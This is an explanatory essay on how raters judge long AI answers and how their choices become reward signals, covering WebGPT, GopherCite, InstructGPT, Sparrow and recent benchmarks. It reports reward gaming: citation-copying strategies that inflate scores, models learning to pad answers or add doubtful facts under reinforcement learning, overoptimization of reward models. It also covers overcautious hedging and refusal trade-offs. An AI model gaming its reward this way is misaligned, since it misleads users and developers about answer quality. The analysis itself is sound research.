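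Raters often find it hard to tell a welcome extra from irrelevant material. The person who asked about jellyfish didn't need to know their water content, but might have enjoyed learning it. Raters know nothing about the asker beyond the question, so they have to imagine who asked it and why. Marking the relevance of each claim, as WebGPT's raters did, at least makes them decide which parts they consider irrelevant.

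A single mark for plausibility is quicker, but it gives less information and raters can apply it unevenly. When asked what makes Swiss watches so sought after, GopherCite answered that they cover the entire price range, from entry-level models to luxury ones. The quotation supports the claim about price range, but doesn't give it as the reason people want the watches. Raters marked the answer as both plausible and supported. When asked whether Tor websites get free domains, GopherCite answered that they don't, and that they use pseudo-domain names ending in ".onion". Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, perhaps because it leaves out whether the names cost anything. Yet the Tor answer arguably comes closer to answering its question than the watch answer does.

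Raters found about 90% of GopherCite's answers plausible on Natural Questions, where a name or a date is often enough. The rate was lower on ELI5, where questions call for explanations. For the version trained with reinforcement learning, the ELI5 rate fell further as the system drew more candidates and kept the one with the highest reward score. The reward model evidently gave high scores to some answers that raters didn't accept as plausible replies.

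### What an answer leaves out

An answer can be supported and on topic and still leave out something the asker needs. When asked how Google Fi works, GopherCite answered that it is a mobile virtual network operator, which provides wireless service without owning the network infrastructure. It didn't mention that Google Fi uses the networks of ordinary phone companies, which is most of what the asker wanted to know. The quotation shown beside the answer explained this. Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, but they could take the omission into account only when choosing between this answer and another.

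To measure completeness, an evaluation needs some idea of what a complete answer contains. Gao and colleagues used a different method for each of ALCE's three datasets:

- Some questions are ambiguous and need several short answers. The question of when the US broke away from England calls for both 1776, when it declared independence, and 1783, the year of the Treaty of Paris. The score is the share of the expected answers that appear word for word, so an answer with only 1776 gets 50%.
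- Others ask for a list, such as the films in which the actress Gong Li appears. Five correct films are enough for full marks, because people often want only a few examples.
- For ELI5, a language model drew up three claims for each question, and the score is the share of them that the answer implies.

The team also tested two ways of cheating that would earn a high reward if rewards were based only on citations. Copying out the top search result and citing it gave almost perfect citation scores, but the answer was unnaturally long. Copying only its first two sentences fixed the length and kept the citation scores high, but the answer covered too little of what the question required.

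ALCE's ambiguous questions are a less obvious example. In 2023, ChatGPT found 40.4% of the expected short answers and had a citation recall of 73.6%. Gao and colleagues then used best-of-n with support as the only criterion, drawing four answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest citation recall. Citation recall rose to 84.8%, but the answers were no more complete, with the share of expected short answers still at about 40%.

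Raters probably overlook omissions more easily than errors. A careful reader can find an error by checking what the answer says, but noticing an omission requires knowing what a good answer would have included. Asking raters to mark claims or highlight misleading phrases doesn't help with omissions, because raters can only mark text that is there. Comparing two answers helps if one contains what the other lacks, but raters may never think of a fact that both leave out.

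*WikiHowQA* (Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence on how well raters spot errors. The researchers took 95 answers to how-to questions and planted mistakes in four out of every five, for example by changing the time for frying onions from five minutes to 15. Raters asked to highlight anything misleading caught only 21% of the planted mistakes. A separate group, who could also click on each sentence to see relevant passages from the source pages, caught 35%. The passages helped most with changed numbers and instructions with an added "don't".

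The experiment by Bolotova and colleagues shows that raters miss most errors even when the errors are in the text they are reading and they can open the sources with one click. It can't show whether omissions are harder to notice, because the team didn't remove anything from the answers. The remedy would also help less with omissions, because the team picked passages to match each sentence of the answer, and those passages were unlikely to cover a topic that the answer never mentioned.

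Writing down the required facts in advance is a more direct solution. If a question asks for the ingredients of a dish, a rater with the full list can check the answer against it for missing items. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) say they list such facts in their benchmark because this makes a missing item easier to catch. They don't report an experiment testing this, but it is very likely true for short lists.

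### Scoring precision and completeness together

Recent evaluations of long answers try to measure both whether the claims are correct and whether the important facts are there. They usually call these factual precision and factual recall. The simplest kind of recall sets a target of *K* facts and gives credit for the supported facts in the answer, *S*, until it reaches the target:

recall = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

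With a target of ten supported claims, the long answer about tides gets full recall for its 18, and the short answer gets 0.4 for its four. The F1 score, which combines recall with the share of claims that are supported, is 0.95 for the long answer and 0.53 for the short one. With a target of four, both answers get full recall, and their F1 scores are 0.95 and 0.89. The short answer therefore scores either far below the long one or close to it, depending on the target.

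*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) makes the same criticism, that a suitable *K* is hard to choose, and adds that the formula doesn't identify which facts are missing. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) point out that the original version set the target at the median number of claims that a group of models produced, so wordy models raise the target whether or not the question needs a long answer.

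The alternative is to list the facts themselves. *VeriFact* (2025) introduced FactRBench, a set of 1,096 prompts that come with reference facts for measuring recall and evidence for checking the claims in an answer. Jafari and colleagues build the list automatically. Their system searches for pages about the question, has a language model break them into short factual statements, and merges duplicates. A model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. These ratings combine into an importance score, and weighted recall is:

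weighted recall = importance of the facts covered / importance of all the reference facts

Suppose the list for the tides question has three facts, each weighted by importance: the explanation of the two bulges (1), the effect of the Sun (0.5) and the location of the world's largest tides (0.25). An answer that gives only the explanation covers one of the three facts, but its weighted recall is 57% (1 out of 1.75).

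Jafari and colleagues tested six models on 183 requests for biographies and 200 prompts from each of two broader sets, LongFact and LongForm. They conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, and cover the most important facts better than the full list of facts. The unweighted scores support the first conclusion for biographies and LongForm. For example, GPT-4o-mini had 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall on LongForm. But on LongFact, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

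All the scores are low, partly because the models were small or already old by 2026. Another reason is that a claim counts towards precision only if the retrieved pages support it, and the pages neither supported nor contradicted most claims. Many of those claims may well be true. The reference facts come from the same pages, so a poor search makes both measures less reliable.

Chen and colleagues relied more on people to prepare the list of facts that a complete answer should contain. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they are looking at, such as what a dish is and how to make it. A language model drafted the questions and the facts, and human annotators checked and revised them.

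Some of the facts form lists in which every item is required, such as the core ingredients of a dish. Others form open lists, such as dishes that use a certain ingredient, where naming any two may be enough. For a process, the order of the steps can matter too. Fixed rules then turn these requirements into yes-or-no checks that a model grader can apply one at a time. For example, an open list of seven dishes becomes one important check for naming at least two of them and seven less important checks, one for each dish.

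The checks fall into three tiers: facts that a correct answer must contain, facts that clearly improve it, and background. In each tier, the grader counts the checks that the answer meets (*M*), partly meets (*P*), misses (*S*) and contradicts (*C*), and the score is:

tier score = (*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*)

An answer that meets eight of ten checks and omits the facts for the other two scores 0.8. If it gets those two facts wrong instead, it scores (8 − 4) / (8 + 4), or 0.33. The scoring deliberately ranks a cautious answer above a confidently wrong one. The final score weights the essential tier at 0.6, the useful tier at 0.3 and the background tier at 0.1. If a question has checks in every tier, an answer with all of the essential facts and nothing else scores 0.6.

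The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Part of the difficulty was recognising the object in the photograph, but all models' scores rose by roughly the same amount in a text-only version, so recognition doesn't explain the ranking. A bigger concern is that Chen and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro to draft the questions and the required facts. The annotators' corrections should limit any advantage this gave the model, but its drafts may still have influenced what the benchmark counts as a complete answer.

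### How the rules affect length

Training a model on any of these scores rewards it for changing how much it writes. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The table compares a five-claim answer with a 20-claim answer.

| Rule | 5 claims | 20 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Any: chance that the answer passes | 77% | 36% |
| Count: expected number of unsupported claims | 0.25 | 1 |
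| Share: expected share of unsupported claims | 5% | 5% |
| Target of ten supported facts: expected recall | 0.48 | about 1 |

The "any" and count rules both reward short answers, even though the model is equally reliable in both cases. Under either rule, the safest answer makes a single indisputable claim. Under the share rule, length makes no difference if the extra claims are as reliable as the rest, but a model can raise its score by adding easy ones. Suppose the short answer about tides had five more claims, such as "the Moon orbits the Earth", and the rater accepted them as common knowledge. Nine of its ten claims would then be supported, the same share as in the long answer. Judging relevance should prevent this, because a rater who checks only for support has no reason to object to padding.

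A model could also raise its share of supported claims to four out of four by cutting the one unsupported claim. That improves the answer if the claim was a doubtful aside. But if the claim explained the second tide, the answer no longer answers the question, even though it gets a perfect score for support.

Scoring completeness discourages such cuts, but by itself it rewards a model for including as much as possible. In Jafari and colleagues' results on LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per answer and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was slightly higher, at 44.4% against 42.6%, but its precision was much lower, at 28.6% against 38.6%. Length may not be the whole explanation, since these are different models, and the team found no clear trade-off between precision and recall among the other models. They conclude that longer answers are neither necessary nor sufficient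 for better factuality.

Researchers can also tell raters how to judge length, regardless of the raters' own preferences. Menick and colleagues told GopherCite's raters that answers requiring less reading are better, for example because the evidence is shorter. For the comparison with Reddit answers, they said that more detail was better only until it became a burden to read. With these instructions, raters can decide how long is long enough for each question, which a fixed target of ten facts doesn't allow.

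GAMUT's score ignores material that no check covers, such as a dish that isn't on the list, so it doesn't discourage padding or even false claims about side issues. But a wrong guess about a required fact lowers the score. If an answer meets six of ten checks in a tier and misses three, and the model might get the tenth fact wrong, leaving that fact out gives a score of 0.6. Including it gives 0.7 if it is right and 0.36 if it contradicts the check, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above roughly 70%.

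## Putting the criteria in order

Raters who have judged support, completeness and relevance still have to decide which answer is better, and the criteria often favour different answers. Take three answers to the question of why there are two high tides a day:

- Answer A explains that the sea bulges on both sides of the Earth, which answers the core question. It adds two useful facts with good support: tides are larger around the new and full Moon, and high tides come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart. It also mentions, with nothing to back it up, that tides in Canada's Bay of Fundy can exceed 15 metres.
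- Answer B explains the two bulges, with good support, and stops there.
- Answer C says that the Moon's gravity pulls on the sea, and adds that tides are larger around the new and full Moon. Both claims have good support, but C never explains the second tide.

Most people would rank B above C, because C doesn't answer the question. A is harder to place because it is the most informative of the three but also the only one with an unsupported claim. Developers can tell raters how to treat an answer like A or leave the decision to each rater.

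### The orders developers published

WebGPT's raters had the most detailed order. For the overall rating, Nakano and colleagues asked them to consider five things, starting with the most important:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it has additional helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
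5. how much irrelevant information it contains

A rater who applied this list literally would rank the answers B, C, A. Answer A is worse than both others on the first item because of the Bay of Fundy, and B is better than C on the second. But the team told raters to follow the list only roughly and to use their best judgment, so a rater could still prefer A to C. Irrelevant information could move up the list in extreme cases, for example if an answer included only one good sentence about tides in a long history of the Moon landings.

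The gap between the first and fourth items means that raters have to distinguish an unsupported claim from a badly cited one. Suppose an answer cites its third reference for a claim that only the second supports. This is presumably just a citation error, because the support exists. If none of the references supported the claim, the fault would be much more serious.

Two of the team's concerns help explain why unsupported information comes first. Nakano and colleagues worried that citations make WebGPT's answers look authoritative, and that users, who already tend to trust automated systems too much (automation bias), would rely on the answers more than they should. A false claim does more damage in an answer that looks well researched. The team also wanted raters to judge consistently, which was one reason for having them judge support instead of truth. Raters have more room to disagree about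 which extra facts a stranger would find helpful than about whether a claim is supported.

The same team, Nakano and colleagues, did not rank the criteria when it compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit's. Raters judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow, and which would be more helpful, all things considered, to the person who asked. The team wanted these judgments to be closer to those of real users, who don't follow set rules. It acknowledges that this makes it harder to know which criteria raters are using.

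Menick and colleagues required GopherCite's raters to prefer an answer that was both plausible and supported over one that wasn't both. In all other cases, raters could choose freely. The team suggested favoring helpful answers, answers that required less reading, and answers in natural, fluent English, but didn't rank these considerations.

Under this rule, an answer that meets only one of the two requirements has no official advantage over one that meets neither. In the tides example, B meets both. A fails on support because the evidence has to back the whole answer. C probably fails on plausibility, although the Swiss watch example shows that raters could be lenient about this. B therefore beats both A and C, and the rater decides between those two. Many raters would probably choose A because it is more helpful. A rater who accepted C as plausible would have to put A last.

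To learn how raters used this freedom, Menick and colleagues also required them to explain each choice in at least seven words and specify which parts of the answers mattered. The team discouraged ties, allowing them only if two answers were nearly identical or the rater was genuinely unsure.

The priority order changed when raters compared the system's answers with Reddit answers. The team removed support from the firm rule because the evidence no longer appeared in a separate box. A plausible answer still ranked above an implausible one, but raters could choose whether to consider how convincing, helpful and fluent an answer was, and whether it had a reasonable amount of detail. Both A and B are plausible, so a rater could now prefer A for its extra facts.

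Volunteers for the OpenAssistant project wrote and ranked replies to train an open chatbot. LAION's *Guidelines* for the project put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost" without ranking one above the other. Raters should also penalise replies that lack necessary warnings, are hard to read, or bury the requested information under unnecessary detail, but they shouldn't reward or penalise length itself.

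LAION asks raters to research whether a reply is accurate. The claim about the Bay of Fundy is true, so A would probably come first. If it were false, raters would have little to guide them in choosing between A and C, because the definition of a bad reply covers both incorrect information and failure to engage with the request. Accuracy clearly takes priority in only one situation, where a reply that admits to not knowing the answer ranks above an incorrect one.

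### Why InstructGPT had two orders

Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data. For the final evaluations, they had raters put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, they explain, "this is what we really care about".

Ouyang and colleagues had practical reasons for training a model on priorities they didn't hold. The criteria conflict most sharply when a user asks for something harmful. If raters put harmlessness first, they will prefer refusals, and the model will learn to refuse. The team wasn't ready to decide when it should. The right amount of refusal depends on the application, so they thought developers should be able to adjust it after training. For example, a customer service chatbot shouldn't write abusive messages, but a researcher might need some to train a filter that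 detects them. A model could also overgeneralize and refuse innocent requests.

Raters were also in a poor position to judge harm. Earlier in the project, the team asked them to mark potentially harmful outputs, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

These are good reasons for not putting harmlessness first, but they apply much less to truthfulness. A model can answer a question about tides accurately without refusing anything. Truthfulness and helpfulness can conflict when a user wants something dishonest, such as a fake product review, but most factual questions don't create that conflict. The training order applied to requests of every kind, most of which weren't questions to answer. A team training a model only for question answering would have had less reason to put truthfulness second.

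Because of this choice, the models follow the user's instruction in most cases, even if that could lead to harm. The team calls this perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Truthfulness suffered less than one might expect. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the supplied text, such as summarising an article, InstructGPT's outputs contained invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters who put helpfulness first probably still marked down invented details, because they make a summary much less helpful. This is weaker evidence about open questions, such as one about tides, where raters have no supplied text to check the answer against and may not notice an invented fact.

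In the final evaluations, which put truthfulness and harmlessness first, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs 85% of the time over those of the equally large GPT-3. The model evidently did well under this order even though it was trained under a different one. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, so many of these comparisons would have come out the same way under either order.

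The evaluation instructions define three overlapping criteria. A helpful output does what the user meant, even if the user asked for it badly, and doesn't ramble. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why a politician went to jail when she never did, the output should correct the mistake, and replying that the reason isn't clear counts as misleading. A harmless output, among other things, doesn't give bad real-world advice. A wrong answer about medicine therefore fails all three criteria, whichever is given priority.

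When the criteria do conflict, raters should usually prefer the more truthful and harmless output. They should make an exception and prefer the more helpful one if three conditions all hold:

- it is much more helpful
- it is only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task isn't in a high-stakes area, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice

Suppose raters count the unsupported claim in A as a small fault in truthfulness. B then beats A, because two extra facts don't make A *much* more helpful. But A beats C, because A answers the question, its fault is slight, and the stakes are low for a question about tides, so the order is B, A, C. If the question were about how much medicine to give a child, and the answers had the same strengths and faults, the exception would no longer apply and C would rank above A.

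Under the instructions, when outputs are about equally helpful but have different faults, raters should rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or call a tie if they can't tell which that is. For borderline cases, they should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

### Three ways to combine criteria

These instructions combine criteria in different ways. In a *strict order*, the rater compares two answers on the most important criterion and moves to the next only if they tie, so the winner is the answer with the higher mark on the first criterion where they differ. Dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter. WebGPT's list would be a strict order if raters applied it exactly.

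Under a *threshold followed by free choice*, raters must prefer any answer that meets certain requirements to any that doesn't. When both answers meet them, or neither does, raters use their own judgment. GopherCite uses this method.

In a *weighted sum*, each criterion has a weight, and the answer with the highest total wins:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

A strength on one criterion can then make up for a weakness on another. None of the four teams gave raters numerical weights, although rubrics often include them. A rater who weighs all the criteria before giving an overall rating is probably doing something similar without numbers.

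The effect of a strict order depends on how finely raters measure the first criterion. Suppose two answers make 20 claims each, and every claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported. If raters check only whether an answer contains anything unsupported, the two answers differ 46% of the time. They tie the other 54% of the time, and raters then consider whether each answers the core question. If raters count the unsupported claims instead, the answers differ 69% of the time, so raters consider the core question in fewer than a third of comparisons. The criterion in WebGPT's list is "whether or not" there is unsupported information, so raters reach the core question more often than they would with a count.

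To see how a weighted sum treats the three answers about tides, suppose that answering the core question is worth 3 points, each useful fact is worth 0.75, and an unsupported claim costs *u* points:

- A scores 3 + 2 × 0.75 − *u* = 4.5 − *u*
- B scores 3
- C scores 0.75

B ranks above A when *u* is more than 1.5, the value of A's two extra facts. C ranks above A only when *u* is more than 3.75, the value of answering the core question plus the one useful fact that A has and C lacks.

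| Way of combining the criteria | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Strict order, helpfulness first | A, B, C |
| Strict order, support first | B, C, A |
| Threshold: plausible and supported | B, then A or C as the rater prefers |
| Weighted sum, *u* below 1.5 | A, B, C |
| Weighted sum, *u* between 1.5 and 3.75 | B, A, C |
| Weighted sum, *u* above 3.75 | B, C, A |

The point values are invented, and other values would move the boundaries. If useful facts were worth half as much, for example, B would overtake A at 0.75 and C would overtake A at 3.375. But any positive values leave a middle range in which an unsupported claim outweighs a few extra facts but not an answer to the question. Neither strict order allows for that judgment, but InstructGPT's evaluation instructions do, since they also produce the order B, A, C for an ordinary question. Their condition about high-stakes areas has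 the same effect as raising *u* when a mistake could do serious harm.

An exception stated in words can make preferences circular. A rater might compare a thin answer with no errors, a much more helpful one with one error, and a third that is much more helpful again but has two errors. If one extra error counts as "slightly less truthful", the second answer beats the first and the third beats the second. But if two extra errors are more than slight, the first answer beats the third. InstructGPT's raters had to rank several outputs for the same prompt, so in a case like this they couldn't have followed the instructions for every pair. A weighted sum with fixed weights avoids the problem because it gives each answer a single score.

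### Should support come first?

All of these methods rank B highest, except putting helpfulness first and using a very low *u*. Whether to put support first depends on whether C, which misses the question, should rank above A, which answers it but includes an unsupported claim.

The best argument for this ranking is that readers are much more likely to notice when an answer misses the question than when a claim lacks support. Someone who reads C can see that it doesn't explain the second tide and can ask again or look elsewhere, but nothing in the text of A shows that one claim has less support than the others. Even the WikiHowQA raters, who were looking for errors, missed most of them, and ordinary readers would probably miss more. If the claim is false and the reader acts on it, A could do more harm than an answer that misses the question.

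Nakano and colleagues allowed for an answer's faults to outweigh everything useful in it, even in their short instructions for the Reddit comparison. If only one answer appeared, raters scored it from "very bad" to "very good". "Bad" meant about as helpful as having no answer, and "very bad" meant worse than that, for example because the answer was very misleading.

Another argument concerns what a model learns from the scores. Suppose it could add an optional fact to its answer, and there is a probability *p* that raters will find the fact supported. If they do, the answer gains 0.75 points, and if they don't, it loses *u*. Adding the fact raises the expected score only if

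*p* > *u* / (*u* + 0.75)

If *u* is 0.25, the model gains by adding any fact with more than a 25% chance of being supported, so it would learn to include many facts that are probably unsupported. The chance must be above 67% if *u* is 1.5, and above 83% if *u* is 3.75. The threshold is lower for the answer to the core question, which is worth 3 points: 33% if *u* is 1.5, and 56% if *u* is 3.75. This seems sensible, since answering the question justifies more risk than adding an aside. Under a strict order with support first, any doubt about a claim is a reason to leave it out, even if the claim is the answer.

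The main argument against putting support first is that unsupported claims are often true. The claim about the Bay of Fundy is true, and it would be strange to tell someone who wanted to understand tides that C was the better answer because A included that claim. The problem gets worse if raters must find a source for every claim, since A would then rank below C even if its only fault were an uncited remark that the Moon goes round the Earth. WebGPT's priority order is much more reasonable with its own definition of support than with a stricter one, and a developer who borrowed only the order could end up with a far harsher policy.

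WebGPT's first item also treats an unsupported aside the same as an unsupported answer to the core question. A weighted sum can distinguish them by making *u* larger for claims that matter more. A rater using WebGPT's list could distinguish them only by relying on the permission to apply the list roughly.

There is also some evidence that rewarding caution can make answers less useful. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. It listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight, then several possible outcomes, the last being that the pumpkin would be completely destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty. They picked this example to illustrate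 the problem, and being humble isn't the same as avoiding unsupported claims. Still, the model hedged even though helpfulness was officially the most important criterion in training. Putting support first could make such answers more common, since raters will find few unsupported claims in an answer that makes few claims.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the answer flags its unsupported claims. LAION tells people writing replies to make sure that users know when information is unverified. If A had marked the figure for the Bay of Fundy as uncertain, the reader could have ignored it or looked it up. The strongest reason for a heavy penalty is that readers can't spot unsupported claims, and this mostly doesn't apply when the answer flags them. Raters could then reasonably penalize a claim that comes with a warning much less than one stated as fact.

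No single order seems right for every question. For a question about tides, ranking C above A gives too much weight to a small fault. For a question about a child's medicine, the same ranking is sensible, because the parent can look elsewhere for a missing answer but may act on a wrong one. The most useful idea in these instructions is therefore InstructGPT's condition about high-stakes areas, which lets the penalty for a mistake depend on its consequences.

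That flexibility makes the rater's job harder. To apply InstructGPT's exception, a rater has to decide what counts as "much" more helpful, what counts as "slightly" less truthful, and whether the subject is high-stakes, and two raters could differ on any of these. WebGPT's order often requires only a judgment about support. How closely raters follow either order is a separate question. Ouyang and colleagues call for more research on how different instructions change raters' choices and, in turn, the model's behaviour. A direct test would have raters judge the same pairs of answers under two different orders, then train a model on each set of choices.

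## Turning ratings into a training signal

Raters are given instructions such as WebGPT's priority order, but the reward model learns only from the choices they make. Training turns those choices into scores, and this determines how much an unsupported claim lowers an answer's score. The resulting penalty can be quite different from the intended one.

### From choices to scores

Nakano and colleagues started from the version of WebGPT that they had trained on human demonstrations. They removed its last layer, which produces words, and trained the network to output a single number for an answer and its references. Write *r*(A) and *r*(B) for the scores of two answers to the same question. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

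P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

| A's lead in reward | Predicted chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 57% |
| 0.85 | 70% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and Elo chess ratings are based on the same idea. The predictions depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding five points to every score would not change them. A comparison therefore can't show whether two answers are both good or both bad.

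Training adjusts the network to make its predictions fit the raters' choices. If *p* is the predicted probability that the rater prefers A, the cross-entropy loss for one comparison is:

loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B. With a prediction of 73% for A, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so confident wrong predictions produce the largest losses. WebGPT set *y* to 0.5 for ties, which makes the loss smallest when the two scores are equal.

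If the same kind of pair comes up many times and raters choose A in 70% of cases, the average loss is lowest when *p* is 0.7, which requires a lead of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. The size of a lead thus reflects how consistently raters choose an answer. Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better" before training, so the lead doesn't reflect how strongly raters prefer that answer.

Training a reward model on raters' choices between pairs of answers can distort the relative importance of faults. Suppose two answers are identical except for an obvious typing error in one, and 95% of raters choose the clean version. The typing error then lowers the score by 2.9 points. If another pair differs only in an invented statistic, and 70% of raters choose the version without it, the statistic lowers the score by 0.85 points. The reward model would penalize the typing error more than three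 times as heavily, even if every rater who noticed the invented statistic thought it was far worse.

### How a priority order becomes an exchange rate

In the tides example, answers A and B both explain why there are two high tides a day, but A adds two useful facts and an unsupported claim about the Bay of Fundy. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equal, raters reject the one with an unsupported claim 70% of the time and choose the one with an extra useful fact 57% of the time. The unsupported claim then lowers an answer's score by 0.85, and each useful fact raises it by 0.3.

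A's two useful facts add 0.6 to its score, which isn't enough to offset the unsupported claim. B leads by 0.25, so the model predicts that 56% of raters will prefer it. A third useful fact would bring the total added to 0.9 and put A ahead by 0.05. WebGPT's list, taken literally, puts B first however many useful facts A contains, but in the reward model three extra facts outweigh one unsupported claim.

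A single score could still represent a strict order if the penalty for an unsupported claim were large enough. If answers never have more than five extras, worth 1.5 points together, the penalty has to exceed 1.5, and raters would have to reject unsupported claims at least 82% of the time. WebGPT's list also ranks avoiding unsupported information above answering the core question. If answering it is worth 2.2 points, meaning 90% of raters prefer the answer that does so, the penalty has to exceed the combined 3.7 points, and raters would have to reject unsupported claims about 98% of the time.

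Raters are unlikely to be that consistent. WebGPT's raters agreed only 73% of the time, partly because the instructions allowed them their own judgment. Even raters who wanted to follow the order strictly would miss some errors. In the WikiHowQA experiment, raters who could open the relevant passages caught 35% of planted mistakes. If raters always rejected an answer when they caught its mistake, and otherwise chose at random, they would reject it 67.5% of the time. A mistake would then lower an answer's score by only 0.73 points, even though raters treated every mistake they caught as decisive.

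These sums assume that each strength or fault has a fixed value and that these values can be added together. A reward model is a neural network, so it can learn more complicated patterns, such as that a third extra is worth less than the first, or that unsupported claims matter more in medical answers. But it can learn them only if the raters' choices show them clearly enough.

The exchange rate matters more once developers optimize against the score. When A has three extras, 51% of raters are predicted to prefer it to B, but best-of-n would choose A every time because it always takes the higher score.

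Reinforcement learning can go further by changing what the model writes. With these values, adding an optional fact raises the expected reward if raters are more than 74% likely to find it supported. Ten facts that are each 80% likely to be found supported would raise the expected reward by 0.7 and add two unsupported claims on average. A model trained to maximize this reward would learn to add such facts, even though the developers told raters that unsupported information matters most.

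Optimization also exploits plain mistakes in the reward model, which is called overoptimization. To check for it, Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on separate data and used it to score the answers selected by the first. The second model's scores predicted human preferences well for best-of-n with n up to 64. The team expected it to overestimate human preference for the selected answers at much larger values of n, because selection would eventually exploit its mistakes too.

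Reinforcement learning helped WebGPT less than best-of-64 did. Raters preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to those of the imitation-trained model 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64, and combining the two methods gave little further benefit. The team suggests overoptimization as one explanation. Best-of-64 also gets 64 attempts at browsing and answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

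Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.8 percentage points. WebGPT's final reward models used about 16,000 comparisons, so at ten minutes each, doubling that number would take raters about 2,700 more hours. The added comparisons would also only make the model better at predicting the raters' choices, so if those choices don't follow the priority order, collecting more of them won't fix the problem.

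### Predicting the other judgments too

Nakano and colleagues also tried to use some of the raters' more detailed judgments through an *auxiliary loss*, which trains the network to predict a second judgment alongside the overall rating. The hope was that learning to recognise unsupported claims would help the network predict overall ratings, but its accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't improve significantly.

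Menick and colleagues trained GopherCite's reward model to predict a preference score for each answer and, separately, whether raters would mark the answer as both plausible and supported. The training loss was the average of the losses for the two tasks. The model's input contained only the question, the answer and the quotation, which was the same evidence raters had.

The reward model was good at finding answers that met both requirements. On Natural Questions, raters found 50% of single draws from the imitation-trained model plausible and supported, compared with 80% of the answers the reward model chose from 64 draws. On ELI5, the rate rose from 36% to 58%. These gains come from the whole reward model and don't show how much the second prediction contributed. GopherCite's raters had to prefer an answer that met both requirements to one that didn't, so the preference data already contained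 much of the same information.

Glaese and colleagues report that auxiliary losses improved preference predictions for Sparrow. One of these losses trained the model to predict the same plausible-and-supported judgment for answers with evidence. WebGPT's disappointing result may be partly due to having too few detailed judgments, since its raters could skip them in nine out of ten comparisons for most of the project. Sparrow's raters, by contrast, judged the plausibility and support of every candidate with evidence before choosing one.

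A comparison can't show that both answers are bad, so Sparrow's second addition let raters mark all the candidates as bad. In training, the team treated this as if the raters had chosen an imaginary extra answer with a score of zero, roughly the average reward. This trained the model to score the real candidates below zero. The team also added an answer from an unrelated conversation to each comparison, so that the model would learn to give off-topic answers low scores.

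An auxiliary loss can help a reward model detect unsupported claims, but it doesn't change how heavily raters penalised them. If raters let three useful facts outweigh an unsupported claim, answers like that will still get high scores from a more accurate preference model. To change that, a developer has to use the second prediction, of whether an answer is supported, when choosing the answer. For example, the developer could discard every candidate that probably isn't supported and then take the remaining one with the highest preference score. The system would then apply the firm rule that GopherCite set for its raters.

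### Keeping the rewards apart

Sparrow's training used two reward models, one for preferences and one for rules of conduct. To produce data on rules, a person received one rule, such as not offering medical advice, tried to steer a conversation so that Sparrow would break it, and then judged whether it had. The rule model takes a conversation and the text of a rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke it, so one model can handle all the rules.

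When Sparrow chooses among several candidates, it combines the two kinds of score by multiplying them. Write *r* for a candidate's preference score, *r̄* for the average preference score, σ for the logistic function and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ for the estimated probabilities that the candidate follows each of *n* rules:

score = σ(*r* − *r̄*) × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A probability of zero for any rule makes the whole score zero, but the exponent weakens each rule's effect as the number of rules grows. Suppose there are 23 rules, and the model is 99% sure that a candidate breaks one of them and certain that it follows the rest. The second factor is then 0.01^(1/23), or about 0.82. If the candidate's preference score is one point above average, its total is 0.73 × 0.82, or 0.60, which beats the 0.50 of an average candidate that follows every rule. With only one rule, the candidate that breaks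 it would score below 0.01.

For reinforcement learning, Glaese and colleagues instead added the preference score to the average rule score, after putting preference and rule scores on a common scale by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. They then subtracted small penalties for length and a large one for bad formatting.

Rescaling also affects how much a rule violation counts relative to preference. If there were 23 rules, each scored 0 or 1, violating a rule that Sparrow breaks in 20% of its replies would lower the reward as much as a drop of about 0.11 standard deviations in preference. For a rule it breaks in only 1% of replies, the equivalent drop would be about 0.44, because a rare event is further from the average. The penalty for a rule therefore depends on how often the model currently breaks it, regardless of the rule's importance.

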